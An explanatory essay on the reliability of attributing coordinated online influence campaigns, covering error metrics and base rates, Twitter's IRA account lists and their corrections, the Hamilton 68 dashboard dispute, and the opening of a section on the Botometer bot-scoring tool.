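# How Reliable Is Forensic Attribution of Coordinated Online Campaigns?

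## What attribution claims and how its errors are counted

In a coordinated online campaign, many social media accounts act together by arrangement to push a message, a person or a product. Many such campaigns are open and harmless, but others hide who runs them. Over the past decade, a growing number of platform security teams, university groups, think tanks, commercial investigators and government agencies have worked to find the hidden ones. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) places one of the first documented cases on a South Korean platform in 2012. The subject became famous because of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose employees ran fake American accounts around the US election of 2016. Facebook and Twitter announced 147 takedowns of influence operations between 2018 and 2020, according to Brookings'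 *How disinformation evolved in 2020*.

Attribution means naming who is behind a group of accounts that have been linked to each other. That may be the operator, who runs the accounts, or the sponsor, who ordered or paid for the work. In *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) warn that wrong attributions can lead platforms to censor real people and governments to impose sanctions on mistaken grounds, and that false accusations can shift the debate before a vote. In a 2020 survey of the field, a third of respondents called the lack of shared standards an important concern.

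### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "This was a coordinated campaign by X" contains five claims: the accounts act alike, they do so by arrangement, they deceive others about who they are, a particular operator runs them, and a particular sponsor backs that operator. Proving one claim does not prove the next. The kind of evidence also changes, from public posts for the first claim to payments and internal documents that very few people see for the last.

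Showing that accounts behave alike is the easy part of attribution. Every account leaves behavioural traces, which are recorded actions, such as reposts, links, hashtags and posting times, that an analyst can compare between accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 papers and found that most detection methods follow the same steps. The analyst picks a set of accounts, often the most active ones, and links any two that did the same thing, such as reposting the same post. The analyst then weights each link by how similar the two accounts are, often giving less weight to viral items, discards the weak links, and uses an algorithm to find tight groups in what remains. The resulting similarity network depends heavily on choices for which theory offers little guidance. Researchers typically set the cut-off for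 weak links arbitrarily, and the window within which two actions count as simultaneous ranges from one second to a week or more across the studies.

Arrangement is a claim about why the accounts are alike. Two strangers who support the same party may read the same newspaper, share the same article and use the same trending hashtag without any arrangement. To infer arrangement from likeness by statistics alone, one needs a null model, a calculation of how much likeness would arise among accounts acting independently, and Mannocci and colleagues report that the field has no well-defined one. Direct evidence is better, such as a message telling people what to post and when. Grégoire (2021), in *The Coordination Assessment*, a guide from the research group EU DisinfoLab, recommends searching other platforms for such messages. The British consumer organisation Which? did this and found Facebook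 groups recruiting people to review Amazon products in exchange for money or free goods. Shared secrets are also strong evidence. Facebook (2018), in a series of posts on how its investigators work, rated two groups both holding stolen data before it was published as much stronger evidence than open contact in a public forum.

Deception concerns the people behind the accounts, and posts reveal it only indirectly. EU DisinfoLab came to doubt that one "journalist" on the website EU Chronicles existed because the time stamps on the articles kept ending in 9 and left no time for sleep. Academic papers mostly rely on bot scores, which are software estimates of how automated an account is. Mannocci and colleagues consider these scores a poor proxy for inauthenticity because they err in both directions. Some bots are openly labeled as bots, while trolls and dissidents hide their identities but write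 their posts by hand.

Naming an operator requires evidence of control, and even apparently hard evidence can mislead. Facebook warned against just blaming the owner of the internet address behind a fake registration, since operators use commercial servers or break into innocent people's computers. Identifying the sponsor is harder still. Facebook borrowed a ten-step scale of state responsibility from the researcher Jason Healey, which runs from attacks that a state actively tries to stop to attacks by people who work as part of the government. It placed the 2016 theft and leaking of emails by Russian military intelligence at the far end, as "state-integrated". It noted that most observers put the IRA somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". That range is wide, which is one reason careful attributions state how confident they are.

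On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour but declined to say who ran them. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, and some of the group's techniques matched the IRA's. But genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA material, the techniques were by then public and anyone could copy them, and the technical forensics did not support high confidence. Facebook therefore concluded that the accounts were alike, coordinated and deceptive, but did not name an operator. It passed its findings to US law enforcement, which had far more information. Facebook could still remove the accounts because enforcing its rules did not require identifying who ran them.

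Most detection software stops well before that point. Mannocci and colleagues separate detection, which examines actions, from characterisation, in which human analysts use various indicators to try to learn about actors and intent. They list attribution separately, as an open challenge. The recent video detector in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* is typical. It links accounts that post in synchrony, write similar captions, reuse the same media or repeat the same sequence of hashtags. These are all measures of similarity, so the detector does not test whether anyone is pretending to be someone else.

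### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour and the honest kind

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) in July 2018 for groups of Pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines it more narrowly, as particularly sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the network "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has deleted that condition, so a political purpose is no longer required.

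Attributing a campaign also does not establish that its posts are false. In Facebook's 2019 policy update, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher explained that most of what such campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from real people. Facebook acted on the deceptive conduct. Gleicher also wrote that in a CIB case the company would remove authentic accounts directly involved along with the fake ones, so being on a removal list does not prove an account was fake.

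Coordination is ordinary, and it is a main source of power for groups without money. Trending lists and ranking systems reward many people doing the same thing at once, so a fan club, a protest movement or a trade union tells its supporters which hashtag to use and when, and sometimes gives them the text. A union and its members do this under their own names because they want to show how many they are. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with video clips of their idols until hardly anyone could use the tags for their original purpose, as The Intercept (2020) reported, and fans of the band BTS raised money under #MatchAMillion. Any similarity network would pick these people out, and it would be right to do so if the claim is only that they acted alike.

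The same month, teenagers on TikTok organised a mass reservation of tickets they did not intend to use for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as CIB because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users. That reading of the rule is defensible, though the Trump campaign was certainly misled. By contrast, Mannocci and colleagues point to participants in the Arab Spring who hid their names from government surveillance, which made their coordination inauthentic but largely harmless in intent.

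A finding of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) means that a company judged a campaign to have broken its own rule as it stood at the time, and other companies may judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit saw one-sided, low-quality content that broke none of its rules. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argued that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree", and that actors of every kind would exploit the ambiguity.

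### What platforms see and what outsiders see

A platform holds records that the public can't see, such as the time and IP address of each login, the device used, the phone number that confirmed the account, and the card used to buy an advertisement. Two accounts may post about unrelated subjects in different languages and still share a phone. Investigators can use such records to infer that accounts are under common control, rather than merely similar. But a platform has little information about what its users do elsewhere, and Facebook acknowledged that law enforcement can draw connections off the platform that its own staff cannot.

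Outsiders work from public posts and profiles. The dataset that Seckin and colleagues assembled records each post's text, time, language, posting application, hashtags, links and mentions, and whom it reposted or answered. It also includes each account's profile text, creation date and follower counts, but nothing on devices, phones or payments. Skilled analysts can still learn a good deal from such data. Grégoire recounts how the Stanford Internet Observatory noticed four accounts switching from one posting application to another for the same few tweets, a strong sign of a single manager or close cooperation. When EU DisinfoLab came under attack on Twitter, it found near-identical tweets from different accounts, some less than three seconds apart, and Twitter later removed about 600 accounts.

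This is why an outsider usually spots something odd and the platform then checks its logs. In July 2018, the security company FireEye alerted Facebook to a network originating from Iran, and Facebook then found further accounts. The platform's investigation is the weak point, because the public gets its conclusion without the logs behind it.

Even the public half of the evidence has become harder to reach. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, withdrew the free interface that academics used to download posts, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union, by contrast, now requires more access. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month must, among other duties, give researchers access to their data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services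 Act*). Reddit joined the list of these platforms in August 2026. According to the Irish regulator's guidance, researchers must first consider whether public data, which they request directly from the platform, would be enough; if not, they can apply for vetted status (Coimisiún na Meán, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks (RPC, 2026, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*).

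In principle, an outsider in 2026 could ask for the kind of record on which a platform bases an attribution, but in practice much depends on the platform's goodwill. If the platform objects to a request, researchers and regulators have little opportunity to verify the objection, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. The European Commission has fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how that decision also bears on researchers' access to public data. Elon Musk is seeking to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

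### Counting the errors

Suppose a method flags some accounts as members of a campaign, and the true membership is known. Every account then falls into one of four groups: campaign accounts the method flagged (true positives, TP), innocent accounts it flagged (false positives, FP), campaign accounts it missed (false negatives, FN), and innocent accounts it did not flag (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

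- Recall, the share of the campaign's accounts that the method finds: TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it flags: FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision, the share of flagged accounts that truly belong to the campaign: TP / (TP + FP)
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some methods give each account a score instead of a flag. For these, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen control account. Control accounts are ones that researchers presume to be ordinary and that posted on the same topics at the same time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every campaign account scored higher than every control account.

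The base rate, the share of all examined accounts that really belong to a campaign, is the quantity people most often forget. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are in a campaign, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would find 900 campaign accounts. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 innocent accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, would be 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one innocent account in 1,110.

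Plain accuracy conceals all this. The detector judges 99% of the accounts correctly, and a detector that never flagged anyone would manage 99.9%.

The base rate in a research dataset is a by-product of how the data were collected. In the dataset from Seckin and colleagues, one campaign attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates has 240 campaign accounts and 370 control accounts, while the second of two Chinese campaigns has 191 and 35,806. A hypothetical detector with the same recall and false-positive rate on both would score as follows.

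| Accounts examined | In the campaign | Innocent | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined platform | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.15 |
| China_2 | 191 | 35,806 | 172 | 358 | 32% | 0.48 |
| Egypt_UAE | 240 | 370 | 216 | 4 | 98% | 0.94 |

The detector is the same in all three rows, and so is its AUC, which is 0.945 if the flag is its only output. A high AUC, or a high F1 on a roughly balanced test, is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent people the method would flag on a whole platform.

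Defenders of these methods fairly reply that nobody should use them that way. An investigator who starts from a tip examines a few thousand accounts around a suspicious hashtag, where the base rate may be far higher than one in 1,000, and then checks the flagged accounts by hand. Even on the imagined platform, the detector helps narrow the search, because one in 12 flagged accounts belongs to the campaign, compared with one in 1,000 overall. Grégoire, who wanted to automate parts of the work, still insisted that only humans can eliminate the false positives. The defense does not cover anyone who publishes an unchecked list of flagged accounts, or a percentage derived from it, as a finding.

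### The weak answer key

All these measures require the true membership list, which nobody outside the campaign has. Researchers instead use labelled operations, which are sets of accounts that a platform has removed and publicly tied to a named campaign. Seckin and colleagues collected 26 of these operations, which the platform had attributed to 16 state actors, and added about 303,000 control accounts. They chose controls that had used one of a campaign's hashtags on the same day as a campaign account, and collected up to 100 of each control's posts from that day.

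The labelled data contain only what a platform looked for, found and chose to publish. *Hoodwinked* (2020), from the London think tank ISD, warns that without independent access to data, Facebook's removals may show the company "finding what it looks for" rather than a neutral picture of what exists. Meta states that its threat reports do not cover all its enforcement. Gaps can also be large within a single campaign. In June 2020 Twitter released 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's governing party, the AKP. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compares these with 7,973 accounts, live on the platform, that were suspected of belonging to Turkish operations. The suspicion is the study's own, so the number suggests that Twitter's list may be incomplete but doesn't measure how much is missing. A platform's list can also wrongly include people who had nothing to do with the campaign.

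The control data also has problems, as Seckin and colleagues acknowledge. A hashtag such as #crypto brings in both ordinary users and spammers who run networks of fake accounts to manipulate currency prices. The dataset labels those spammers as controls, so correctly detecting one counts as a false positive. Campaign and control accounts also differ in ways unrelated to deception. A campaign account comes with its full history, sometimes covering years, while a control account typically comes with only short stretches. A learning algorithm could score well by picking up on these differences in how the researchers gathered the data.

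These faults bias the scores in different directions. Unlabelled networks among the controls make precision look worse than it is. Recall probably looks better than it is, because it counts only campaigns that a platform has already caught. If the platform caught them partly because the accounts behaved alike, a method that measures similarity is being tested on campaigns that are easy for it to detect. An operation careful enough to avoid similarity would be absent from both the flagged accounts and the labelled campaigns, so failing to detect it would not affect any score.

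Labelled data are scarce, and most of the published work concerns Twitter. Many studies therefore validate their method without labels, by checking the flagged accounts for known signs of coordination. Mannocci and colleagues point out that this procedure has no objective ground truth.

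## Two lists of Russian-linked Twitter accounts, 2017–2018

In the autumn of 2017, Twitter and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, each kept a list of accounts they linked to Russia. The Alliance used its list to run a website called Hamilton 68. Both started from accounts they already considered Russian or pro-Russian and looked for similar ones. Twitter could use its private logs to compare accounts, while the Alliance had only public posts. They also meant different things by listing an account.

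### How Twitter built its list

Twitter gave Congress two counts in late 2017 that people often confuse. One was 36,746, the number of automated accounts that had posted about the US election and showed some sign of a Russian connection. Twitter counted a connection if the holder had created the account in Russia, registered it with a Russian phone or email address, used a display name in Cyrillic letters, or logged in from a Russian IP address. These criteria could include accounts not run by Russians and miss accounts that were. Bulgarians also write their names in Cyrillic, and an American may log in from a Moscow hotel, while a Russian operator with a rented American server and an American phone number would show none of these signs.

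Twitter used a different search to produce the other count, the 2,752 accounts it tied to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Edgett (2018) described the search to the Senate Judiciary Committee on Twitter's behalf in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*. The company took accounts it already knew to be the IRA's and searched the whole platform for others that shared their behaviour and "account identity features". Edgett did not say which features counted or how many had to match, so no outsider can repeat the search. By January 2018 Twitter had found another 1,062 accounts, for a total of 3,814. If every addition was correct, the original list had contained at most about 72% of the IRA accounts.

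Twitter was also slow to act, despite having access to its own logs. One IRA account, @TEN_GOP, posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee. The real party complained to Twitter three times between September 2016 and August 2017, and Twitter took 11 months to close the account. By then the fake account had 152,099 followers, while the real party's account had 13,800. The party could tell the account was fake without seeing Twitter's logs, because it knew it was not running the account.

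The best independent support for Twitter's attribution came from prosecutors. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the IRA, two other companies and 13 Russians. The indictment named @TEN_GOP as an IRA account, described the agency's departments and budget, and traced its funding to companies belonging to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It also quoted an email in which an employee told a relative that the FBI had caught them and that she was busy covering their tracks. Twitter's logs could hardly have supplied this kind of evidence about the operator and the sponsor. An indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Prigozhin's companies in 2020 before any trial, but Prigozhin said in 2023 that he had founded the agency. The indictment supported Twitter's claim that the operation existed, but it named only a handful of Twitter accounts, so the public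 has to rely on Twitter's word for nearly all the others on its list.

### The real people on it

Congress published the 2,752 account names, which let others look for mistakes. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, Clemson University researchers who were building their own database of the IRA's tweets, judged that 20 or more of the accounts belonged to real people. WIRED verified four of them. Seven accounts from the original list were missing from the version released in 2018. Edgett also told the Senate that Twitter had returned "a few compromised accounts" to their legitimate owners, so some of the suspended accounts had been hijacked.

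Twenty out of 2,752 is 0.7%, which is only a lower bound on Twitter's error rate, because nobody investigated a random sample of the accounts. The researchers noticed accounts whose posts looked wrong for a troll, and a journalist could verify only people she could reach and who would talk. Both methods could miss a real person who posted little, used a false name or never heard about the list. The lower bound also depends on the researchers' judgement, since a well-made fake American looks like a real one. Counting only the accounts that WIRED verified lowers it to four in 2,752, or 0.15%.

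Actually estimating the list's error rate would require a random sample and reliable outside evidence about each account in it. A small sample could be enough. If an auditor checked 59 randomly chosen accounts and all 59 were the IRA's, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 5% of the list was wrong, because an error rate of 5% or more would produce that result less than one time in twenty (0.95 to the 59th power is about 0.048). Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 accounts without a mistake. The outside evidence would be harder to get, because somebody would have to find out who ran each account. For a suspended account with an invented name, that may be impossible without Twitter's help.

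Mistakes on the list also affected people who weren't on it. In January 2018, Twitter began emailing 677,775 people in the United States who had followed one of the suspended accounts or had reposted or liked one of their tweets (Twitter, 2018). In that announcement, the company called the accounts "potentially connected" to the IRA, whereas Edgett's answers used the unhedged phrase "IRA-linked accounts."

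### When the trolls were Venezuelan

Twitter's largest known error was mistaking one trolling network for another. In October 2018 the company published the tweets of more than 3,800 IRA accounts for researchers. On 8 February 2019 it withdrew 228 of them, about 6%, because it now believed that a trolling network in Venezuela had run them. According to Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019), company officials said that the accounts had several things in common with the IRA's, including registration through the same relatively obscure provider of broadband phone service.

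That is the kind of private, technical signal outsiders wish they had, but it was misleading. Unrelated operators can use the same small phone company, and trolls in several countries may choose it because it is cheap or asks few questions. Twitter seems to have correctly identified the 228 accounts as working together but misidentified who was running them. In June 2019 Twitter added 33 related accounts to its archive and said that a commercial entity originating in Venezuela appeared to have operated them, after early signs had pointed to the IRA.

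The correction undermined earlier research more than the 6% figure suggests. In mid-2017 the misattributed accounts had posted a large number of links to a website called ReportSecret, whose articles were mostly copied from an American partisan site. Bloomberg reported in August 2018 that such stories made up as much as 95% of the IRA's English-language activity in October 2017, and the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed a chart of the apparent surge at a hearing. The surge disappeared from the data once Twitter moved the accounts. Because some accounts tweet far more than others, a small number of misattributed accounts can produce nearly all of the behaviour that an analyst attributes to the whole group.

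Warren, whose own database needed revising, told Bloomberg that it is relatively easy to see that accounts are coordinated but hard to tie them to an actor, "even with all of Twitter's behind-the-scenes data". Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, said much the same. Twitter could find and correct this mistake because it kept investigating and had more records to consult. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Edgett (2018) argued that outsiders often overestimate the number of fake and automated accounts because they cannot see such records, though Twitter also had a commercial interest in low estimates.

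### How Hamilton 68 chose its 600 accounts

The Alliance for Securing Democracy launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard of constantly updated charts, in August 2017. It showed which hashtags, topics and links 600 unnamed Twitter accounts had used most over the previous 48 hours, and which were rising fastest.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes how the team picked the accounts. The team began with three networks of thousands of accounts each. The first grew out of people who had promoted disinformation at the same time as the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik. The second grew out of openly pro-Russian users and their followers. The third consisted of accounts that appeared to use automation to boost the others. To find these accounts, the team looked for far more interaction inside the network than an account's follower count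 would explain.

The team then scored every account. "Influence" measured how many interactions an account drew from others in the network, "exposure" measured how many it directed at them, and "engagement" was the sum of the two. The most advanced score, "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. Roughly, an account that directs 80 of every 100 replies and reposts to members of the network scores higher than one that directs 10 to them. A high score meant that the account resembled the seeds, the accounts used to start the search. Because the full calculation could take weeks or months, the team trained a machine-learning algorithm to approximate it from earlier scores and hand-coded examples.

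In-groupness measures how closely an account associates with others in the group. A Russian employee with a false American name would score highly, but so might a retired American who dislikes US policy in Syria, reads RT and reposts people who agree. The Alliance acknowledged this in its methodology, which lists three types of user: accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" pro-Russian users with loose ties to the government or none, and users whom the other two groups had influenced and who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network. It did not publish how many of the 600 accounts fell into each type.

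The Alliance believed that its list was "at least 98 percent accurate", which left as many as 12 accounts that might not be relevant. Accuracy here meant relevance, so the retired American counts as a correct entry if he really does amplify Russian themes, and the list could be 98% accurate with hardly any Russians on it. The figure is a claim about precision, as the previous section defines it, and precision depends on what the analyst was trying to find. Anyone who read "98 percent accurate" next to "tracks Russian influence operations" could easily have concluded that 588 of the 600 accounts were Russian operatives, which the Alliance never claimed.

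It is also unclear how anyone established the 98%. The methodology refers to two earlier papers, about violent extremists and supporters of Islamic State, for tests of the scores. Islamic State supporters often declared themselves, and closeness to other supporters is a sensible way to find more of them. Secret employment by a foreign state is a different property, and the earlier tests don't show that in-groupness can detect it.

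In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy based the 98% figure on the performance of the scores together with a manual review, writing that "we also manually reviewed the final list". In a January 2023 fact sheet, it wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", because it was studying the network in aggregate. Both statements can be true if the review was a quick pass to remove obvious noise, such as the removal, mentioned in the methodology, of accounts that used a particular application for automated tweeting. But a quick pass cannot support a claim that at most 12 accounts in 600 were wrong. Either the team reviewed every account and the 2023 statement is mistaken, or the 98% rested mostly on scores that the team had tested on other populations.

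### Twitter rebuilds the list

The Alliance kept the names secret, but its software had to request each account's posts from Twitter, and Twitter could see these requests. On 3 October 2017 Roth told colleagues that he had used the requests to reconstruct the list. The public learned of this only in January 2023, when Racket News published Matt Taibbi's *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. After buying Twitter, Elon Musk had given Taibbi and other selected journalists access to internal documents.

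The reconstructed list had 644 accounts, of which 36 (5.6%) had been registered in Russia and 86% were English-language. Twitter staff thought most of the account holders were "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that between a fifth and a third of the accounts were spammy or nearly inactive. In an interview carried by Consortium News, Taibbi said that several of the Russian-registered accounts belonged to RT, Sputnik and Russian embassies, which can be identified without an algorithm. In February 2018 Roth described the accounts as "neither strongly Russian, nor strongly bots", just generally right-leaning users.

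The documents support a narrower criticism of Hamilton 68 than Taibbi's conclusion that it was a "scam". The place where an account was registered is weak evidence of who controls it, whether that place is Russia or elsewhere. IRA personas were designed to look American, and Twitter had told the Senate that it faced technical limits in determining a user's origin. So 36 is not an estimate of the number of Russian-run accounts on Hamilton's list, just as 20 was not an estimate of the number of mistakes on Twitter's.

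Roth was more careful on this point than Taibbi's article suggests. The article quotes him as writing that there was "not good evidence any of them are Russian". InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, quotes more of the email, in which Roth wrote that there was no good evidence that the accounts "are or are not actually Russian". The shorter quotation makes him sound as if he had concluded that the accounts were not Russian, when he was objecting that the Alliance had not shown what it implied.

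Twitter was not neutral, since Hamilton 68 regularly generated stories about how badly Twitter policed itself. But Twitter had login records that the Alliance lacked, and its staff recognised some of the people on the list. Nick Pickles, a policy chief at Twitter, found a British satirist he followed on the list, and could not remember the satirist ever tweeting about Russia. Counting how many of the Hamilton accounts were also on Twitter's IRA list would be an obvious further check, but neither Taibbi's article nor the Alliance's fact sheet gives that number.

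The Alliance for Securing Democracy's reply is better than its critics allow. It said that it had tracked a network that amplified Russian propaganda "either wittingly or unwittingly", that this would naturally include genuine Americans, and that it had said so from the beginning, which the 2017 methodology confirms. In early 2018, when journalists kept getting this wrong, the Alliance repeated in *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that some of the accounts belonged to real users and that many were not in Russia. In its reply, the Alliance also pointed out that some of the supposedly ordinary people whom Taibbi named had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media regularly promoted, and complained that reporters and politicians had misread the dashboard for years. Taibbi answered in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that he had asked the Alliance for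 an explanation before publishing and got none.

There is also some evidence that the list worked as a description of a group. According to the Alliance, the accounts' most common hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia or Syria almost every day. When the accounts tweeted about Ukraine or Syria in the dashboard's first year, they linked to RT more than to any other site. A random collection of Trump supporters would probably not have done that. This evidence is hard to weigh, though, because the list included RT and other official Russian accounts, and the ReportSecret episode shows how much a few busy accounts can skew a total.

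### From the group to a member, or to a hashtag

Even if the Alliance was right that these 600 accounts, taken together, reliably amplified Russian themes, little would follow about any one of them, because the accounts were not alike. The Alliance itself said the group included government-run accounts, enthusiasts and people who had no idea they were in it. Without knowing the proportions, nobody could say whether a given account had a 5% or a 50% chance of belonging to a Russian operative. The Alliance accepted this limit and refused to name the accounts, partly because it was not willing to attribute "even one account incorrectly".

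Most of the public misuse involved hashtags rather than individuals, and the inference is even weaker for hashtags. The dashboard measured how often 600 accounts used a hashtag. To say that Russians launched or drove it, one would also need to know who used it first and what share of its total use came from Russian accounts, and the dashboard showed neither. A hashtag used by 300 of the accounts would have topped the chart whether they had invented it or joined 100,000 other people already using it. *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* warns that a hashtag's presence on the dashboard did not mean that it had originated in the network or owed its success to Russia.

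Reporters had the warning and sometimes passed it on, but headlines tended to omit it. The Anchorage Daily News' *Top Democrats warn of ongoing attack by the Russian government* (2018) reported that many of the accounts were not under direct Russian control and that some echoed Russian efforts unwittingly. In January 2018, during a dispute over government funding, Federal Times' *#SchumerShutdown trending with Russia-linked Twitter bots* (2018) relied on a count of 576 uses of the hashtag in 48 hours, which is less than one use per account for a list of 600 accounts. The headline also called the accounts bots, although the Alliance had said that real people were among them.

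The most damaging case was #ReleaseTheMemo. On 18 January 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee voted to let all members of the House read a classified memo alleging abuses by the FBI, and a campaign to publish the memo spread on Twitter within hours. The hashtag quickly reached the top of the dashboard. Bret Schafer, an analyst who helped run the dashboard, told reporters that he had "never seen any single hashtag" with so much activity behind it, the Portland Press Herald reported. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, both Democrats, then cited the Alliance in a letter asking Twitter and Facebook to investigate "Russian bots and trolls", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity*. The Alliance's complaint about careless readers is harder to accept in full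 because, although its written instructions were cautious, its own analyst was drawing attention to the kind of number that people misread.

Twitter replied that a preliminary analysis of geographical data had found no "significant activity connected to Russia" and that accounts with many followers had helped drive the hashtag, according to The Fiscal Times' *Democrats press Facebook, Twitter again to probe Russia links to Republican memo*. In their next letter, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Send Follow Up Letter to Twitter and Facebook on #ReleaseTheMemo* (2018), the lawmakers objected that Twitter had looked only at original posts, not reposts. They also asked what geographical data it had used and whether it had checked any Russian accounts beyond the IRA's.

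These were good questions. Russian accounts could have amplified the hashtag without posting anything original. Roth's own check, which The Twitter Files quote, has the same gap. He found no sign of a Russian affiliation in any of the accounts behind the first 50 tweets with the hashtag, which is decent evidence about where it started but not about who amplified it later.

The Alliance was partly right about amplification. Its fact sheet states that accounts Twitter later tied to foreign information operations had mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. It goes too far in adding that many of these mentions came from a January 2019 dataset that Twitter had "linked to" the IRA. When Twitter disclosed those 418 Russian accounts, it said it could not definitively link them to the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter removed accounts from overseas that targeted U.S. midterm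 election* (2019). The Alliance's own estimate at the time was that Russian-linked actors made up "a very, very small percentage" of the engagement. Twitter's lists confirmed that some foreign accounts used #ReleaseTheMemo, but these accounts probably made little difference to its size, and there is no evidence that they began it.

The dashboard lacked a comparison group. If the team had also followed 600 conservative American accounts that never linked to RT, it could have seen whether #ReleaseTheMemo was unusually popular among the pro-Russian accounts or just popular with conservatives that week. That comparison would have prevented many of the headlines, though it would not have shown who ran the accounts. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018, partly because of conversations with Twitter. Its successor tracks only accounts that governments and state media openly run, so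 it avoids the attribution problem but no longer covers hidden accounts.

In 2019 Twitter dismissed this kind of research. The company wrote that location, content, posting frequency and followed accounts could never establish that a state was behind an account, and that searching for accounts that resemble known ones was "an equally flawed approach" because it often catches people who merely share a political opinion. This is a fair criticism of Hamilton 68, but according to Edgett, Twitter had itself found the IRA accounts by their resemblance to known ones. The difference is that Twitter could compare phones and logins, while the Alliance compared friends and interests. The case of the broadband phone provider shows that investigators who use private signals must also check how many unrelated people share them.

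### Getting off a list

A wrong entry on Twitter's list did more harm to the account holder than one on the other list. Twitter suspended the account, and Congress published its name as that of a Russian troll. But the holder at least found out, and because the list was public, researchers and journalists could investigate, which is how WIRED found people who had been wrongly listed.

The mistake was hard to prove. Edgett said that Twitter usually asks the user of a suspicious account to verify a phone number or otherwise prove that a human is in control. That can clear someone of being a bot, but IRA employees were also human and could own phones. An American mistaken for one would have to show who he was and that he was not working for a company in St Petersburg, without being told which signals had counted against him.

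People on the Hamilton list could not contest their inclusion because the Alliance kept the names secret. It had respectable reasons for doing so. Real operators would have abandoned exposed accounts and opened new ones, and the Alliance thought it unethical to link people publicly to a disinformation campaign when they might not know they had played a part in it. It also said that it never gave the names to anyone who might use them against the account holders. But the secrecy meant that no outsider could check the 98% figure, and people on the list learned of their inclusion only about five years later, when Taibbi began calling them. One of them, Dave Shestokas, a lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution, called his inclusion "incredible".

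Twitter could have told the people on the list sooner. Roth wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance didn't, and staff wrote in early 2018 that the people on it deserved to know. Colleagues who worried about the company's relations with the Alliance advised against a public fight. Twitter spokespeople privately warned some reporters off the story, with little success.

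The Digital Services Act now gives account holders in the European Union stronger rights against platforms, but these rights do not apply to a list kept by a think tank. A platform that suspends an account must generally give its reasons and run a complaints system in which software alone does not decide, and the user can take the dispute to an independent body.

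## Botometer and the counting of bots

Reporters who called the Hamilton 68 accounts bots were making a separate claim from the one about Russia. A bot is an account that software runs, wholly or partly. Automation is different from coordination, which involves several accounts. An account that automatically reposts every tweet tagged #GreenEnergy is a bot even if its owner works with nobody, while the IRA's employees coordinated but typed their posts by hand. From 2014 until 2023, researchers who wanted to count the bots in a debate mostly used Botometer, a public tool developed at Indiana University.

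### How an account got its score

Botometer was originally called BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) wrote in *BotOrNot* that the tool evaluated how closely an account matched the known characteristics of social bots. It could therefore recognise only bots that resembled those already found.

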